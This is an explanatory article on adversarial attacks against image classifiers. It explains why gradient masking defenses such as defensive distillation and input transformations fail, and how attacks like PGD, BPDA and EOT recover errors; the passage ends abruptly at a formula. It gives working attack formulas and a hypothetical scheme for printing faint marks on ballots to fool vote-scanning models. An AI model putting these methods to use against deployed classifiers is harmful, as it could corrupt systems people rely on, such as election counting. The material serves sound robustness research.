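# Why gradient masking does not remove a model's sensitive directions, and how black-box attacks find them

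## What is a sensitive direction, and how does a gradient reveal it?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labeled correctly, and added changes too faint for a person to notice. AlexNet then labeled every altered picture shown in the paper an ostrich. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the weakness back to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier, and credits Biggio and colleagues with independently finding a similar method in 2013. The weakness has persisted through several generations of models, and *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes successful attacks on current systems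 that process images and text together.

Most small changes to an input leave the model's label the same. A sensitive direction is one along which a small step changes the label. An attacker who can compute the model's gradient can use it to find such a direction. Some defenses are therefore designed to make the gradient useless to attackers, a strategy called gradient masking.

### Scores, labels and the decision boundary

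A classifier takes a list of numbers and returns a label. For an image, the numbers are color intensities. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each. That makes 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Write the list as a vector x with d components. The classifier computes one score per class, f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, and returns the class with the highest score:

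label(x) = argmaxₖ fₖ(x)

The scores change gradually as the pixels change, but the label changes only when another class's score becomes the highest. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top two scores tie. The boundary between class i and class j lies where fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x) = 0.

How close an input lies to the boundary depends on how one measures a change δ. Two measures dominate the field:

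- The l2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is ordinary straight-line distance: the square root of the sum of the squared component changes.
- The l-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single component.

Under either norm, the distance from x to the boundary is the size of the smallest δ that changes the label. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make. Under an l-infinity budget, the attacker can change all 3,072 values at once, each by at most ε. An l2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread over many.

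*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard with budgets that are now standard. For CIFAR-10, these are 8/255 in l-infinity (eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file) and 0.5 in l2. A budget is meant to be too small to change what the picture shows. The leaderboard measures robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs for which the classifier gives the correct label at every point within the budget.

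Robust accuracy requires a correct prediction at every allowed point around an input, and computing it exactly is intractable for networks of useful size. Researchers therefore run an attack and count the inputs for which it finds no error. Such an input may be safe, or the attack may have missed an error. The count therefore gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

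High accuracy on ordinary inputs does not guarantee that a classifier will withstand small changes to them. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a set of points that a straight line separates perfectly. A small square around each point shows the changes that an l-infinity budget allows in two dimensions, and the line cuts through several of these squares. The classifier therefore labels every data point correctly, but a small step in the wrong direction can move some of them across the line.

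### Why many small changes add up

The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes. It computes a single score, s(x) = w·x + b, and picks the first class if the score is positive and the second if it is negative. A change δ moves the score by w·δ, the sum of each weight times the change to its component. To lower the score as far as an l-infinity budget permits, the attacker moves every component by the full ε, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. No term then cancels another, and the score falls by

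ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

Suppose four components have weights 2, −1, 0.5 and −1.5, the input's score is 0.4, and ε = 0.1. The four changes lower the score by 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.15, a total of 0.5. The score falls to −0.1 and the label flips, though no single change would have flipped it.

If an image has 3,072 components and every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, the absolute weights add up to 307.2. With a budget of 8/255, about 0.031, the attacker can move the score by roughly 9.6. If the image starts with a score of 3, changing each component by about 0.0098, or two and a half brightness steps out of 255, is enough to reach the boundary.

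A random change of the same size, in which a coin flip decides whether each component goes up or down by 8/255, has much less effect because the contributions mostly cancel. The resulting change in the score averages zero and has a typical size of ε × ‖w‖₂, here about 0.17. Moving the score by 3 would take an outcome about 17 standard deviations from the mean. The coordinated change is about 55 times (the square root of 3,072) as effective as a typical random one, and scaling all the weights up or down would not change this ratio.

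*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives this arithmetic as the main explanation of adversarial examples. As the number of components grows, the change has a larger effect on the score while its l-infinity size stays the same.

The same arithmetic gives the distance to a linear boundary, as *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) sets out. The distance is |s(x)| / ‖w‖₂ in the l2 norm, and |s(x)| divided by the sum of the absolute weights in l-infinity. In the example, these distances are 0.54 and 0.0098. An attacker with the standard l2 budget of 0.5 would fall just short of the boundary, while one with the l-infinity budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) could easily cross it, so a claim of robustness needs to state both its norm and its budget.

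Real networks, though nonlinear, show the same gap between chosen and random changes. Szegedy and colleagues measured it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 raised one small network's error rate on test digits from 2% to 2.2%, while adversarial changes of about the same average size raised it to 100%. In *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved that changing the label typically requires moving on the order of √d times as far in a random direction as in the most sensitive one, as long as the decision boundary does not curve too sharply. Their estimates matched their measurements on deep networks of the time.

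They also proved that if an attacker searches only a randomly chosen subspace with 1% of the input's dimensions, the smallest change that fools the model is only about ten times as large as the smallest such change overall. On a big image, the larger change may still be invisible, so an attacker does not need to find the single best direction.

### From the gradient to an attack

A deep network has no single list of weights w that applies to every input. Close to any particular input, though, it behaves approximately like a linear model, and the input gradient supplies the weights of that model. The starting point is the loss L(θ, x, y), the number that training tries to make small. It is large when a network with parameters θ gives a low probability to the correct label y. The input gradient, written ∇ₓL, lists how fast the loss rises as each component of x increases. For a small change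 δ,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ∇ₓL · δ

This has the same form as the linear classifier, with the gradient in place of w. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes how the loss depends on the weights during training, can just as easily compute how the loss depends on the pixels. One forward pass and one backward pass through the network give all 3,072 components of the gradient.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, turns the gradient into an attack in one step:

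x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

In the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attacker computes the gradient at the original image, keeps only the sign of each component, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear classifier, this is the worst change possible when no pixel can move by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That ε is large, but the digits stay readable because they are almost pure black and white. On a deeper network, where FGSM only approximates the worst change, the same attack produced an error rate of 89.4%.

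Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image steadily along the FGSM direction and found long unbroken stretches of wrong labels. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suggested that adversarial examples might sit in rare pockets, scattered through the input space as densely as the rational numbers among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that a step in any direction with a positive dot product with the gradient can fool the model if it is long enough. If so, sensitive directions are plentiful, and a rough estimate of the gradient can be enough for an attack.

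However, the linear approximation is less reliable for large changes, because the gradient only describes how the model behaves near the original image. Mądry and colleagues found that as the budget grows, successful changes line up less and less with the gradient at that image, and some even point against it.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many short steps and computing a fresh gradient at each one:

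xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget. In each round, the attacker computes the gradient at the current point xᵗ and moves every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then moves the result back to the nearest point within the budget. In l-infinity, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. If a pixel began at 0.500 and ε is 0.031, a value of 0.540 goes back to 0.531. Attackers also keep every pixel between 0 and 1 so that the result is still an image. Repeating the attack from several random starts lowers the chance of missing an input that the model misclassifies.

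Mądry and colleagues showed that the extra steps matter. They tested a CIFAR-10 network that they had hardened by adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. They used a budget of 8/255 throughout.

| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The rows differ only in the attack used. Evaluating the network with FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

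Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Their evidence is experimental and comes from networks whose gradients were informative.

Adversarial training has improved considerably since then, but it hasn't closed the gap between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled the results of 98 hardened CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard, all at the 8/255 budget. On average, they classified 87.49% of images correctly when clean and 53.44% under attack. The most robust model reached 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under attack.

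### What an attacker can see

FGSM and PGD both require the model's weights, and many attackers do not have them. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, sort attackers by how much of the target they can observe. With one further case, that gives four levels of access:

- The whole model. A white-box attacker reads the weights and computes gradients directly. Few outsiders have this much access, but it is the right assumption for a test of the worst case.
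- The scores. A score-based attacker sends inputs to the model and reads back its probabilities or other numerical scores. Each input sent, with the answer it returns, is one query.
- The label. A label-only attacker also sends queries but learns only the winning class. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, worked under this restriction when they attacked classifiers hosted by outside companies.
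- Nothing but a similar model. This attacker never queries the target, and relies on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another.

Attacks at the last three levels are black-box attacks, so the attacker cannot read the target's gradient. Gradient masking is meant to put the white-box attacker in the same position.

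## What does gradient masking do to a model, and why did it look like a defense?

In their paper on attacking hosted classifiers, Papernot and colleagues introduced the term gradient masking for defenses that produce a model without useful gradients. They gave the example of a nearest-neighbor classifier, which assigns each input the label of the most similar training example. The label is constant within each region of the input space and changes only at the edges, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker who relies on FGSM or PGD therefore can't tell which way to push an input, even if the nearest edge is very close.

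*SoK*, a 2016 survey of machine-learning security by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, used the term "gradient masking" for defenses that shrink a model's gradient during training. This seemed a direct way to make the model less sensitive. Deep contractive networks do it by penalizing large derivatives, and label smoothing does it by training the model on softened labels instead of ones and zeros. The survey concluded that if a defense leaves the model's wrong predictions in place, an attacker can still trigger them with adversarial examples made for another model.

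These defenses looked effective because researchers tested them by counting the images on which a known attack failed. If the gradient is exactly zero, FGSM adds ε · sign(0) = 0 and returns the original image. The classifier labels that image correctly, so the test counts it as a success for the defense.

The term "gradient masking" now covers any gradient that is absent, tiny, noisy or misleading while the model's errors remain. Some models develop such gradients by accident, for example during adversarial training. When a defense's design causes the masking, researchers call it "obfuscated gradients".

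### Saturated outputs and defensive distillation

The best-known early case is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). Ordinary distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one. The defensive version uses two networks of the same size and is meant to make the second one harder to fool.

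The method depends on the softmax, the last layer of most classifiers. The softmax turns the raw class scores, called logits and written z₁, z₂ and so on, into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. At T = 1, logits of 6, 4 and 1 give probabilities of about 88%, 12% and under 1%. At T = 100, the same logits give 34%, 33% and 32%. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together but never changes their order.

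Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature such as 100.
2. Run this network on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network on these probabilities, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

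Papernot and colleagues argued that this should help because the derivative of each probability with respect to each pixel contains the factor 1/T. For given logits, a higher temperature therefore makes the output less sensitive. They expected the weights to preserve this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, but acknowledged that this needed further formal analysis.

The first results were impressive. The attack uses the gradient to find the pixels that matter most for a chosen wrong class, then sets them to an extreme value. It stops if it hasn't succeeded after changing 112 pixels. The table shows how often it reached the chosen class in 900 attempts per model.

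| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Defensive distillation changed accuracy on clean images by less than 1.4 percentage points, but it almost eliminated the gradients for most images. At a distillation temperature of T = 100, 7,908 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had an average gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰, compared with 8 for the undistilled network. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that the defense also stopped FGSM.

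The argument holds only for given logits, and training changes the logits. Suppose the second network has to output 88%, 12% and under 1% while its softmax runs at T = 100. Logits of 6, 4 and 1 would give those probabilities at T = 1, but at T = 100 the network has to produce 600, 400 and 100. When the temperature drops to 1, the logits stay that large. The second class's logit is now 200 below the first's, so its probability is about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷.

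A computer working with 32-bit numbers cannot store anything that small. According to *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the exponential becomes exactly zero when the gap exceeds about 103.3. The limit is 16.6 for 16-bit numbers and 744.4 for 64-bit ones. The computed probabilities in the example are therefore exactly 1, 0 and 0.

This removes the gradient. For the usual cross-entropy loss, −log p for the correct class, the derivative with respect to logit i is

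∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the network is right and its probabilities have rounded to 1, 0 and 0, every one of these derivatives is zero. Backpropagation multiplies them by the derivatives of the earlier layers, so every pixel gets a gradient of zero too.

### How Carlini and Wagner undid it

The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, confirmed that the logits had grown. On MNIST, the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. Their main fix was to divide the logits by T before the softmax when computing the gradient. Dividing every logit by the same number doesn't change their order, so the attacker is still working on a classifier with the same decision boundary.

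Carlini and Wagner also simplified how the attack chose pixels. The modified attack reached the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of images on the network distilled at T = 100, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network and had to change more pixels. They had tuned the attack for distilled networks, which slightly favors the ordinary network in this comparison, but there is still no sign that distillation made the classifier safer.

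In August they published a more general attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). It avoids the softmax altogether. To push an image x′ toward a wrong class t, the attacker minimizes the size of the change plus a constant times

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(x′) − zₜ(x′), 0 )

This is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of class t. It reaches zero when the two are equal. With logits of 600 and 400, the difference is 200, and its gradient with respect to the logits does not vanish.

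Carlini and Wagner's new attack succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image in all three norms they tried. Distillation raised the average l2 distance needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong class from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, which they judged to be of marginal value. They then trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found practically no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the distance to the nearest adversarial example their attack could find. The success rate of their version of the older pixel-picking attack still fell rapidly as the temperature rose, as in the original study, so raising the temperature had weakened that attack but left the classifier about as easy to fool as before.

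Dividing the logits by T did not make FGSM work against distilled networks, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) later showed that a targeted version of the gradient sign method does work against them. The formula above suggests a reason. If the loss is the cross-entropy for a wrong class t, the derivative is about −1 for that class and about +1 for the class the network currently predicts. It stays large however confident the network is, as long as the software does not round the probability of t to zero before taking its logarithm.

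A second defense ran into the same numerical limits. Nayebi and Ganguli, in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017), trained networks so that their internal units were saturated, meaning that they operated on the flat ends of their response curves. They also tried a stronger, iterative attack, which usually fooled an ordinary network within one or two iterations but failed in most cases against the saturated network even after 1,000. Brendel and Bethge replied in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017) that the gradients were either exactly zero or numerically unstable. The nonzero gradients were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network, about the size expected from rounding errors, so extra iterations were of little use to the attack.

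### Steps without a usable derivative

By 2018 most new defenses came with tests against iterative attacks, and several reported high accuracy under them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from papers accepted that year at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They chose defenses that were claimed to be robust against white-box attackers but had no mathematical proof of robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, under the attack conditions that each paper had set.

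Some of the defenses contained a step with no useful derivative, which Athalye and colleagues call a shattered gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Changing 0.66 to 0.69 does not change the code, and changing it to 0.71 flips one digit. The derivative is therefore zero except at the jumps, where it does not exist. Another of these defenses processed each image before classifying it, for instance by compressing it as a JPEG file, rounding its colors to fewer levels, or rebuilding it from patches of clean images.

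Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gets around such steps. The attacker runs the image forward through the real model, including the awkward step, and on the backward pass replaces that step with a smooth function that resembles it. Many cleaning steps g return nearly the same image that they received. The attacker can then treat g as the identity function, whose derivative is 1, and simply compute the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image:

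∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

For thermometer encoding, the attack replaces each jump with a ramp when it computes the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but it is accurate enough to lead to an adversarial example over many iterations. The forward pass has to stay exact. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation there too, the attack became many times weaker against one defense and useless against another.

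A gradient can also exist and point the wrong way. One of the nine papers described a method for detecting adversarial examples from an input's distances to its nearest neighbors in a batch of clean data. Software can differentiate those distances, but only for the current set of neighbors, and the set changes as the input moves. An attack that tries to lower the detector's score by following this gradient gets stuck. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of them as normal, against 98% of unaltered images. (The detector's designers had not proposed it as a defense.)

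### Gradients made noisy by randomness

Other defenses make random choices each time they classify an image. Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off some of the network's units. Another enlarges the image to a random size and pads it with zeros at random positions. An attacker who computes one gradient learns how to fool the model under one set of random choices, and the next set may be different.

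The repair is expectation over transformation (EOT), in which the attacker looks for a change that works on average over the random draws t. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))]

At each step, the attacker averages the gradient over several random draws and moves along that average. Athalye and colleagues used ten draws per step against stochastic activation pruning, after fixing a numerical fault that made its gradients explode. Their attack reduced the defended model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031, about the standard 8/255. The defense's designers had tested it only with single-step attacks.

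The designers of the resizing defense tested an attack that covered a small, fixed set of random patterns, and described a larger one as "computationally impossible". EOT draws fresh samples at every step, so it doesn't have to try every pattern. It reduced the defense's accuracy to 0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong in all ten trials.

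### Gradients that vanish or explode in long computations

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN try to clean an image with a generative model, a model that has learned what typical images look like. PixelDefend replaces each input with a similar but more typical image and classifies that. Defense-GAN uses a generator G, which turns a short list of numbers z into an image. It runs many steps of gradient descent to find the z whose image G(z) is closest to the input, then classifies G(z).

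To get a gradient for the whole procedure, an attacker has to backpropagate through every step, as if through one very deep network. The chain rule multiplies together one factor per step. The product of a thousand factors of 0.9 is about 10⁻⁴⁶, which rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point, while the product of a thousand factors of 1.1 is more than 10⁴¹. The PixelDefend paper cited vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required as reasons why an attack on the complete system would not work.

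Reparameterization avoids the long computation by having the attacker search over a new variable z instead of the image x. The attacker writes x = h(z), choosing h so that the cleaning step g does not change h's outputs, i.e. g(h(z)) = h(z). The gradient then needs to pass only through h and the classifier. For Defense-GAN, the natural choice of h is the generator, because a perfect cleaning step would not change an image that the generator can produce.

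Athalye and colleagues found such images for every digit they tried. Fooling the classifier this way took changes about 1.46 times as large as without the defense. But the images did not fool the real Defense-GAN, because its search for the closest G(z) is imperfect and moves them elsewhere. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA against the real system and succeeded 45% of the time. BPDA also broke PixelDefend, with the identity function in place of the cleaning step. Reparameterization therefore showed that an ideal version of Defense-GAN could be broken, but it did not break either defense as built.

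### What the repaired attacks did to the reported accuracy

The next table compares the accuracy some of the papers reported under attack with the accuracy that remained under the repaired attack. The input transformations and the resizing defense were tested on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the other defenses on CIFAR-10.

| Defense | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under repaired attack |
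|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 30% accuracy under attack, compared with roughly 50% for the same adversarial training without the encoding. The designers had trained the model against an attack that the encoding weakened, so the training gave less protection against a stronger one. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust either.

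The defenses in two of the nine papers did not depend on masking, and both used forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for the networks of Mądry and colleagues at a budget of 0.031. That is much lower than 80%, but they could not push the accuracy of either defense below what its designers had reported.

### Masking without a defense

In all of these cases someone had set out to protect a model, but in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found masked gradients in classifiers that nobody had tried to defend. In US elections, machines scan paper ballots and decide whether the voter has filled in each bubble. The researchers trained six kinds of model for this task on images of 40 × 50 pixels. They used their own models because the makers of vote-counting machines had not yet published their methods.

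Their hypothetical attacker is a printing company that adds a faint pattern to an empty bubble so that the machine counts it as marked. They estimated that even a 10% success rate could shift the counted margin by 2.5 percentage points in a race that 12% of voters leave blank.

PGD made no progress against some of the models. For ResNet-20, a standard image network, the gradient was exactly zero at the first step for all 1,000 bubble images in one test. For a small three-layer network, it was zero for all 500 marked bubbles and none of the empty ones. This never happened with a linear classifier.

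The cause was the same as for distillation's zero gradients, but here ordinary training on an easy task was enough to produce it. Mahmood and colleagues traced one case by hand. For one marked image, ResNet-20 produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6. The probability of the wrong class was about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, smaller than any number the 32-bit format can hold at full precision, and the computation returned zero. The derivative pᵢ − yᵢ was therefore zero for both classes, which made the whole input gradient zero. A similar image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 kept a usable gradient. By default, the PyTorch software also uses a less precise number format for some operations on Nvidia chips, which can make zero gradients more common.

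To restore the attack, Mahmood and colleagues changed the loss. They began with the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the gap between the correct class and its strongest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. A task with two classes has no third logit, so they kept only the numerator:

L = z_other − z_correct

This is close to the loss that Carlini and Wagner used in 2016. The next table shows ResNet-20's accuracy against an automatically tuned version of PGD with each loss. One copy of the network was trained only on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles. The other was also trained on artificial examples of the borderline marks that a real machine must be able to handle.

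| Budget | Clear bubbles, cross-entropy | Clear bubbles, new loss | With borderline marks, cross-entropy | With borderline marks, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 100% | 99.5% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 64/255 | 100% | 50.0% | 64.5% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 100% | 0% | 64.4% | 0% |

With a budget of 255/255, the attacker can replace the whole image, so an accuracy of 100% must mean that the attack is failing. The network trained with borderline marks also appears to get safer as the budget grows from 4/255 to 16/255, which is impossible because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does.

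The network trained on clear bubbles still classified every image correctly when attacked with the new loss at 8/255, the largest change that Mahmood and colleagues considered invisible on a screen. The cross-entropy results for that network were therefore correct for small changes, even though the gradients were zero. The network trained with borderline marks failed completely at 4/255, which the attack using cross-entropy had not revealed.

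## Why are the sensitive directions still there when the gradient is hidden?

Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) answer this with a thought experiment in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* Most image classifiers can run in two modes. In probability mode, the model might return "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". A tiny change to the image changes these numbers slightly, and an attacker can use the gradient to find changes that make "cat" more likely. In top-class mode, the model returns only "airplane". A tiny change to the image then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to find those changes. But the model assigns every image the same top class in both modes, so any change that fools it in probability mode also fools it in top-class mode.

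### The argument in steps

The same reasoning applies to any defense that changes a model's scores or gradients but not the labels it predicts. Here x is an image with correct label y, and ε is the perturbation budget.

1. A changed image x′ is an adversarial example for x if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and label(x′) ≠ y.
2. The model plays no part in the first of these conditions, and only its label for x′ matters in the other.
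3. Two models that give every input the same label therefore have the same adversarial examples at every budget. They also have the same decision boundary and the same robust accuracy.
4. A defender can change a model's gradient, or make it zero almost everywhere, without changing any label.
5. A defense that does only this therefore leaves every adversarial example in place, at the same distance as before.

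*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) measures robustness as the average distance from an input to the error set, which is the set of all inputs the model gets wrong. For data on a high-dimensional sphere, it proves an upper limit on this distance that depends on the size of the error set and not on the model that produced it.

Step 4 needs some care, because rewriting a network's weights is not enough to hide its input gradient. In many networks, one can multiply one group of weights by a constant and divide a partner group by the same constant without changing any output. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) proves that such changes can make the gradients with respect to the weights arbitrarily large. The input gradient stays the same, because it depends only on the function the network computes. To mask it, a defender has to change the scores or stop the attacker's software from computing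 the gradient correctly.

The label depends only on which score is highest, so it is easy to change the scores without changing the labels. Multiplying every score by 100, for example, leaves the same score highest.

### A classifier whose gradient rounds to zero

Consider a linear classifier with two classes and the score s(x) = w·x + b, where w has length 1. It turns the score into a probability for the first class:

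p(x) = sigmoid(k·s(x)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k·s(x)))

The constant k sets how confident the classifier is, as 1/T does in the softmax. The classifier picks the first class when p is above one half. That happens exactly when s is positive, so k doesn't affect any label.

For an input that belongs to the first class, the cross-entropy loss is −log p, and its gradient is −k(1 − p)·w. Because w has length 1, the length of the gradient is

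k(1 − p) = k / (1 + exp(k·s))

The next table gives the values for an input with s = 2.

| k | Probability of the wrong class | Length of the loss gradient | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 |
| 100 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁵ | 2 |

The smallest positive number that the 32-bit format can hold is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, as Mahmood and colleagues note. At k = 100, a computer using that format therefore stores the gradient as zero, and FGSM cannot use it to choose a direction. But the distance to the boundary is |s| / ‖w‖₂, which does not depend on k. Moving the input by 2.1 in the direction −w lowers the score to −0.1 and flips the label for any k. After this move, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 48% at k = 1 and about 0.005% at k = 100. The classifier with the hidden gradient therefore assigns almost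 all the probability to the wrong class just past the boundary.

As k grows further, the sigmoid turns into a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary. The output is then just the label, as in top-class mode.

Standard software loses the gradient long before k reaches 100. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, explain that the usual code computes the probability of the correct class and then subtracts 1. If the correct class leads by more than about 16.6, a 32-bit computer rounds its probability to exactly 1, and the difference becomes zero. The limit for 64-bit numbers is 36.7. These limits are lower than the ones at which the exponential itself becomes zero, because a computer can store a very small number but loses it when adding it to 1. Logits of 9, −9 and −9 are already enough to cause the problem. (With several classes, the derivatives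 for the wrong classes survive longer.)

In the linear example the lead is k·s, so the gradient disappears in 32-bit arithmetic once k exceeds about 8.3. At k = 100 the lead is 200, and the usual code returns zero even with 64-bit numbers. To fix faults in training, Barron and colleagues compute the small difference directly instead of subtracting 1. With 64-bit numbers, an attacker could do the same to recover the gradient of 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁵. Its size would not matter to FGSM, which uses only the sign of each component. An easier option is to ignore the probability and follow the gradient of s, which is w.

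Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found the same fault in a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had designed to resist attack. Almost every component of its gradient was zero, which made PGD ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant restored the gradient without changing any predicted label, and PGD then found many more errors.

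The network classified 81.30% of clean test images correctly. With a budget of 0.031, an automatically tuned version of PGD using the cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy only to 79.67%. Croce and Hein also ran AutoAttack, a set of four attacks they proposed as a minimum test for new defenses, and accuracy fell to 40.22%. The network's designers had reported a similar figure, 43.17%, but someone who used only the cross-entropy attack would have concluded that the network was almost immune.

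Croce and Hein designed the DLR loss to avoid this problem. Multiplying all the logits by a constant does not change the loss. Mahmood and colleagues later adapted it for ballots.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) also used rescaling, on a model trained with a variant of adversarial training that gives some examples more weight than others. Multiplying the model's logits by a positive constant before the softmax lowered its measured accuracy by about 11%. This rescaling does not change the label the model predicts for any given input, so the model must already have had those errors.

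### A staircase in front of the model

A gradient can also vanish without any large scores. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, places a staircase function in front of an ordinary model:

h(x) = ceil(c·x) / c

The function h rounds each pixel up to the nearest multiple of 1/c. With c = 255, these multiples match the brightness levels of an ordinary image file, so h returns an image x from such a file unchanged, and the model gives it the same label as it would without h. An attacker who submits ordinary image files can therefore find the same errors. But h is constant between its jumps, so the gradient of the whole model is zero almost everywhere.

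Goodfellow used this example to criticize CLEVER, a method that estimates a lower bound on the distance from an input to the nearest error. CLEVER measures the gradient at many random points near the input, without running an attack, and uses these measurements to estimate how quickly the model's output can change. With the staircase in place, it would almost certainly find a gradient of zero at every point, so it would rate a fragile model as highly robust.

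*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replied that CLEVER uses logits, so saturated probabilities do not affect it, and that if the gradient is masked only locally, some of the many points it samples will probably fall outside the masked region. It accepted that steps with no derivative, such as rounding, needed separate treatment. Gradient masking can therefore still affect an evaluation that relies on gradients, even if the evaluation runs no attacks.

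### A gradient that points the wrong way

Suppose an attacker moves an image a distance t along some direction, and the loss changes by

L(t) = t − 0.02·sin(100t)

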